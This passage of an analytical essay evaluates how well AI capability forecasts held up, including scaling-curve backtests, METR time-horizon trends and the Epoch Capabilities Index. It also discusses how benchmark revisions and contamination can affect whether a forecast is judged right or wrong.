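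They tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. For one family at a time, they hid every model except the smallest, then predicted the larger models' scores. The baselines included Owen's single curve, a curve with a separate offset for each family, a version of Ruan and colleagues' components predicted from compute, and a model that treats every benchmark separately. In their plots of average absolute error, Sloth often beat these baselines. It roughly matched or beat the separate-benchmark model, which suggests that assuming a few shared skills doesn't reduce accuracy and sometimes improves it.

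Polo and colleagues took two precautions against leakage. They never trained on a family's instruction-following versions while testing on its base versions, or the reverse. They also didn't test on an old version such as Llama 2 when its successor, Llama 3, was in the training data. But they kept families from other developers in the training data regardless of release date, so the test didn't restrict training to models released earlier. Developers also often release a family's small and large models together, so a forecast of the large model's result that needs the small one may come only days before that result.

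Forecasters can use release dates instead of compute figures. One method fits a straight line to the best models' chat ratings against release date, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. Ratings like those on Chatbot Arena are available even for leading models whose developers don't disclose compute. In a backtest of six forecasting methods, this one was competitive with the others. It depends on ratings being comparable over time, so private testing and withdrawn results of the kind reported for Llama 4 could distort the forecast.

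### From one generation to the next

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, split their data by time. They used the scores of thousands of open models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many of the models are variants that individual users have trained further, and some are poor, so they predicted the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, as a measure of what a good developer could achieve.

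They divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, then three successive quarters ending in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one. They measured error with the pinball loss, which suits forecasts of a percentile, and the calibration error, which compares the share of models below the curve with the intended 98%. The pinball loss is 0.098 when a model scores 10 points above the predicted 98th percentile but only 0.002 when it scores 10 points below, because most models should be below.

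| Forecast | Pinball loss on later models | Calibration error on later models |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all models | 0.00623 | 3.60 points |
| A constant for each range of compute | 0.00500 | 2.81 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 0.00492 | 2.41 points |
| S-shaped curve | 0.00493 | 2.21 points |

The S-shaped curve has a skill of 0.21 on pinball loss and 0.39 on calibration, compared with the single constant. Most of the improvement in pinball loss comes from knowing a model's compute at all, since a crude set of constants does nearly as well as the curve.

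On four of the six benchmarks, the calibration error was within 2 percentage points. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because only 2% of later models would score above the curve if the forecast were perfect. An error of 2 points means that either 4% do, twice as many as intended, or none do.

Mathematics was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, later models beat the curve more often than expected, especially in the first of the three tests. Zhang and colleagues also used a longer span of data to model how the attainable score varies with model size and date. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% on the earliest date to 94% on the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%.

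Scores on MMLU-Pro rose by 37 points even though it was one of the four benchmarks with a stable curve. This is probably partly because developers now train models of a given size on more text, which raises their compute. Slow drift, too small to notice from one quarter to the next, may also have contributed. The main tests cover forecasts only one quarter ahead and leave out later models whose compute is outside the range of the earlier ones. They provide good evidence for short forecasts within that range, but much less for a forecast several years ahead at ten times the compute.

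Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026. Because they ran the tests themselves, the risk of selective reporting is much lower. The curves fitted to the leaderboard generally stayed above the best new scores, again except on MATH Level 5. Most of the forecasts therefore weren't too low, but a curve that was much too high would also have passed this test.

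### METR's trend a year later

METR's time horizons allow a simple check on a widely used trend. Kwa and colleagues published the 207-day doubling time in March 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives that model a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in February 2026. The forecast for that date is 60 × 2^(346/207), or 191 minutes, and METR measured about 12 hours. Other doubling times in the 2025 work give different forecasts:

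| Assumption | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | – | 1 hour |
| Slow end of the 95% interval | 240 days | 2.7 hours |
| Main estimate | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| Models from 2023 onwards | 172 days | 4.0 hours |
| Fast end of the 95% interval | 166 days | 4.2 hours |
| Models from 2024 only | about three months | about 14 hours |

The main forecast was too low by 1.9 doublings and the assumption of no progress by 3.6, so the forecast had a skill of 0.47 on a logarithmic scale. Horizons grew quickly, as predicted, but the measured horizon was nearly four times as long as the forecast. The best horizon doubled about every 97 days over these 346 days.

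The forecast closest to the result used the fewest models. This is weak evidence for fitting only recent data, because a wide enough set of assumptions will usually include one that gives an accurate forecast. Before the result was known, the same data could have supported forecasts from about 3 to 14 hours.

One weakness of the comparison is that it starts from a single model, which might have been above or below the trend. Starting from o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, raises the forecast to 4.9 hours. Another is that the 60-minute starting figure predates METR's March 2026 correction to its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the correct figure is 48 minutes, the forecast falls to 2.5 hours and the miss gets larger.

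The 12-hour figure is uncertain, but even the lower figures of about seven and eight hours from METR's other analyses are well above 4.2 hours, the fast end of the interval. However, that interval covers only uncertainty in the slope. A prediction interval would also allow for the scatter of individual models and would be wider, so a result outside the slope's interval does not by itself show that the trend has changed.

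There may be no measured result to check forecasts against when they extend much further ahead. Even at a 207-day doubling time, a trend that starts at 60 minutes in February 2025 reaches 16 hours in June 2027, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

### The Epoch index and its conversion to time horizons

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend three years ahead. Assuming growth of 0.55 units a year, they expected the best model to reach about 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The full forecast can't be tested until then, but the first year can be checked against the current Epoch Capabilities Index once the scores are converted to the same scale.

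On the original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 units, 0.84 below GPT-5. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the same gap is 20 points. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, with a 95% interval of 11 to 16.

The forecast for thirteen months after GPT-5's August 2025 release is about 164, or 162 to 167 across the interval for the growth rate. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167, the top of the range. The forecast was much closer than an assumption of no change, which gives 150, and also closer than a line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, which gives 161.

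Another Epoch AI page, with data up to the start of September 2026, gives a growth rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. This is close to the forecast of 13, but the two estimates share more than a year of data, so they would probably have been similar even if progress had changed somewhat in 2026.

The conversion between scales is another weakness. If the index's reference model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 1.97 units, the forecast becomes 168 instead of 164. Epoch AI has also changed the fitting method and added benchmarks since the forecast. The two reference models fix the scale between 130 and 150, but GPT-6 Astra is well above both, so its score depends more on newer benchmarks and the assumed shape of the curve.

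Ho and colleagues also converted their forecast into a time horizon, using their formula of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. Combining benchmarks helped in their check on randomly held-out models, where the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for a formula based on GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% over 18 individual benchmarks.

With a random split, however, the formula is fitted to models released shortly before and after most of the hidden ones. The test shows that the formula can fill gaps within the period, but it would pass even if the relation broke down for every model after 2025. To test a forecast, the analyst would have to fit the formula to models released before some date and predict the horizons of those released after it. The capability estimates for the later models would also have to exclude METR's results, which the current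 index includes.

A rough calculation suggests that the formula still worked reasonably well a few months later. Adding half a year of growth to GPT-5's 2.65 units gives 2.92 units in February 2026, which converts to about 8 hours, or 7 to 10 hours across the interval for the growth rate. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or a little over 8 hours with its best-predicting curve. The 8-hour estimate is much closer than the 3.2 hours from METR's trend, but it starts six months later and relies on newer models. It was also calculated after the result was known, and with only one model, it is impossible to distinguish an error in the formula from an error in the growth rate.

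A difference of 0.1 capability units, about two months of progress, changes the time horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Seventeen weeks is 2,856 hours in calendar weeks, or 680 hours in 40-hour work weeks. The value of 4.4 units in their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which matches neither. Their text also puts the three-year rise in capability at 1.65 units, while a figure caption gives 1.8. Readers can treat these discrepancies as rounding in a rough forecast, but anyone testing the forecast in 2028 would need a single number and a definition of a week.

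### When the measure changes before the forecast comes due

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when it adds data, so past values change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts o1 at 142.3, and a later Epoch AI table puts it at 142.7. At 14 points a year, the 0.4-point difference is about ten days of progress. This revision matters only for forecasts that depend on a sharp threshold, such as whether any model reaches 160 by the end of a year.

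Other revisions have been much larger. When METR added tasks in January 2026, its estimate of one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%. That is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 207-day doubling time. A revision of that size could turn a forecast from right to wrong even if no new model had been released.

A forecast should therefore state which edition will be used to score it. The simplest rule is to use the first value published for the new model, even if it changes later. Another is to rerun the original method on the original benchmarks, which keeps the scale fixed but fails once models score close to 100% on most of those benchmarks. Forecasting a difference within one edition, such as 17 points above GPT-5, removes shifts that affect every model equally, but doesn't correct for stretching of the scale.

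*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, shows how to commit to one edition of the data. It froze Epoch AI's data as of April 2026, preregistered its analysis, and deposited the underlying benchmark scores so that others could build a different index from them. It also repeated the analysis with the Artificial Analysis index. Only 55% of the papers could be assessed with that index, but the results for the first two hypotheses kept the same direction. A forecaster could likewise publish a second measure in advance, in case the first changes too much to test the forecast against.

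A forecast can fail because the benchmark is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and a report in The Decoder. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could not legitimately pass any of them, its score would stop near 84%, and a forecast of 90% would fail however good the model was.

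FrontierMath had a similar issue. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors that affected 42% of the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Anyone with a forecast for the original version then had to decide whether a score on the new one counted.

Mixing versions of a test can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the best model scores 8% one year and 24% the next on a 100-question test, and a straight line through the logits predicts 53% for the third year. Then the test's designers find that 20 questions have wrong answer keys and remove them. The next model scores 62% on the corrected test, 9 points above the forecast, but it would have scored 50% on the original, 3 points below. If the forecaster rescores the two earlier models on the corrected test, they get 10% and 30%, and the refitted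 line predicts 62%, which matches the new model's score. The forecaster can avoid the problem by stating in advance that, if the test is corrected, they will rescore the old models and refit the line with the same code.

A benchmark can also become easier if developers train on its questions once they are public. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest from February 2025. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older mathematics test, and checked whether models released after the contest did better than expected. Those models did slightly better, but across 90 models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Modest contamination is still possible, and the check would miss any contamination that raised scores on both tests together.
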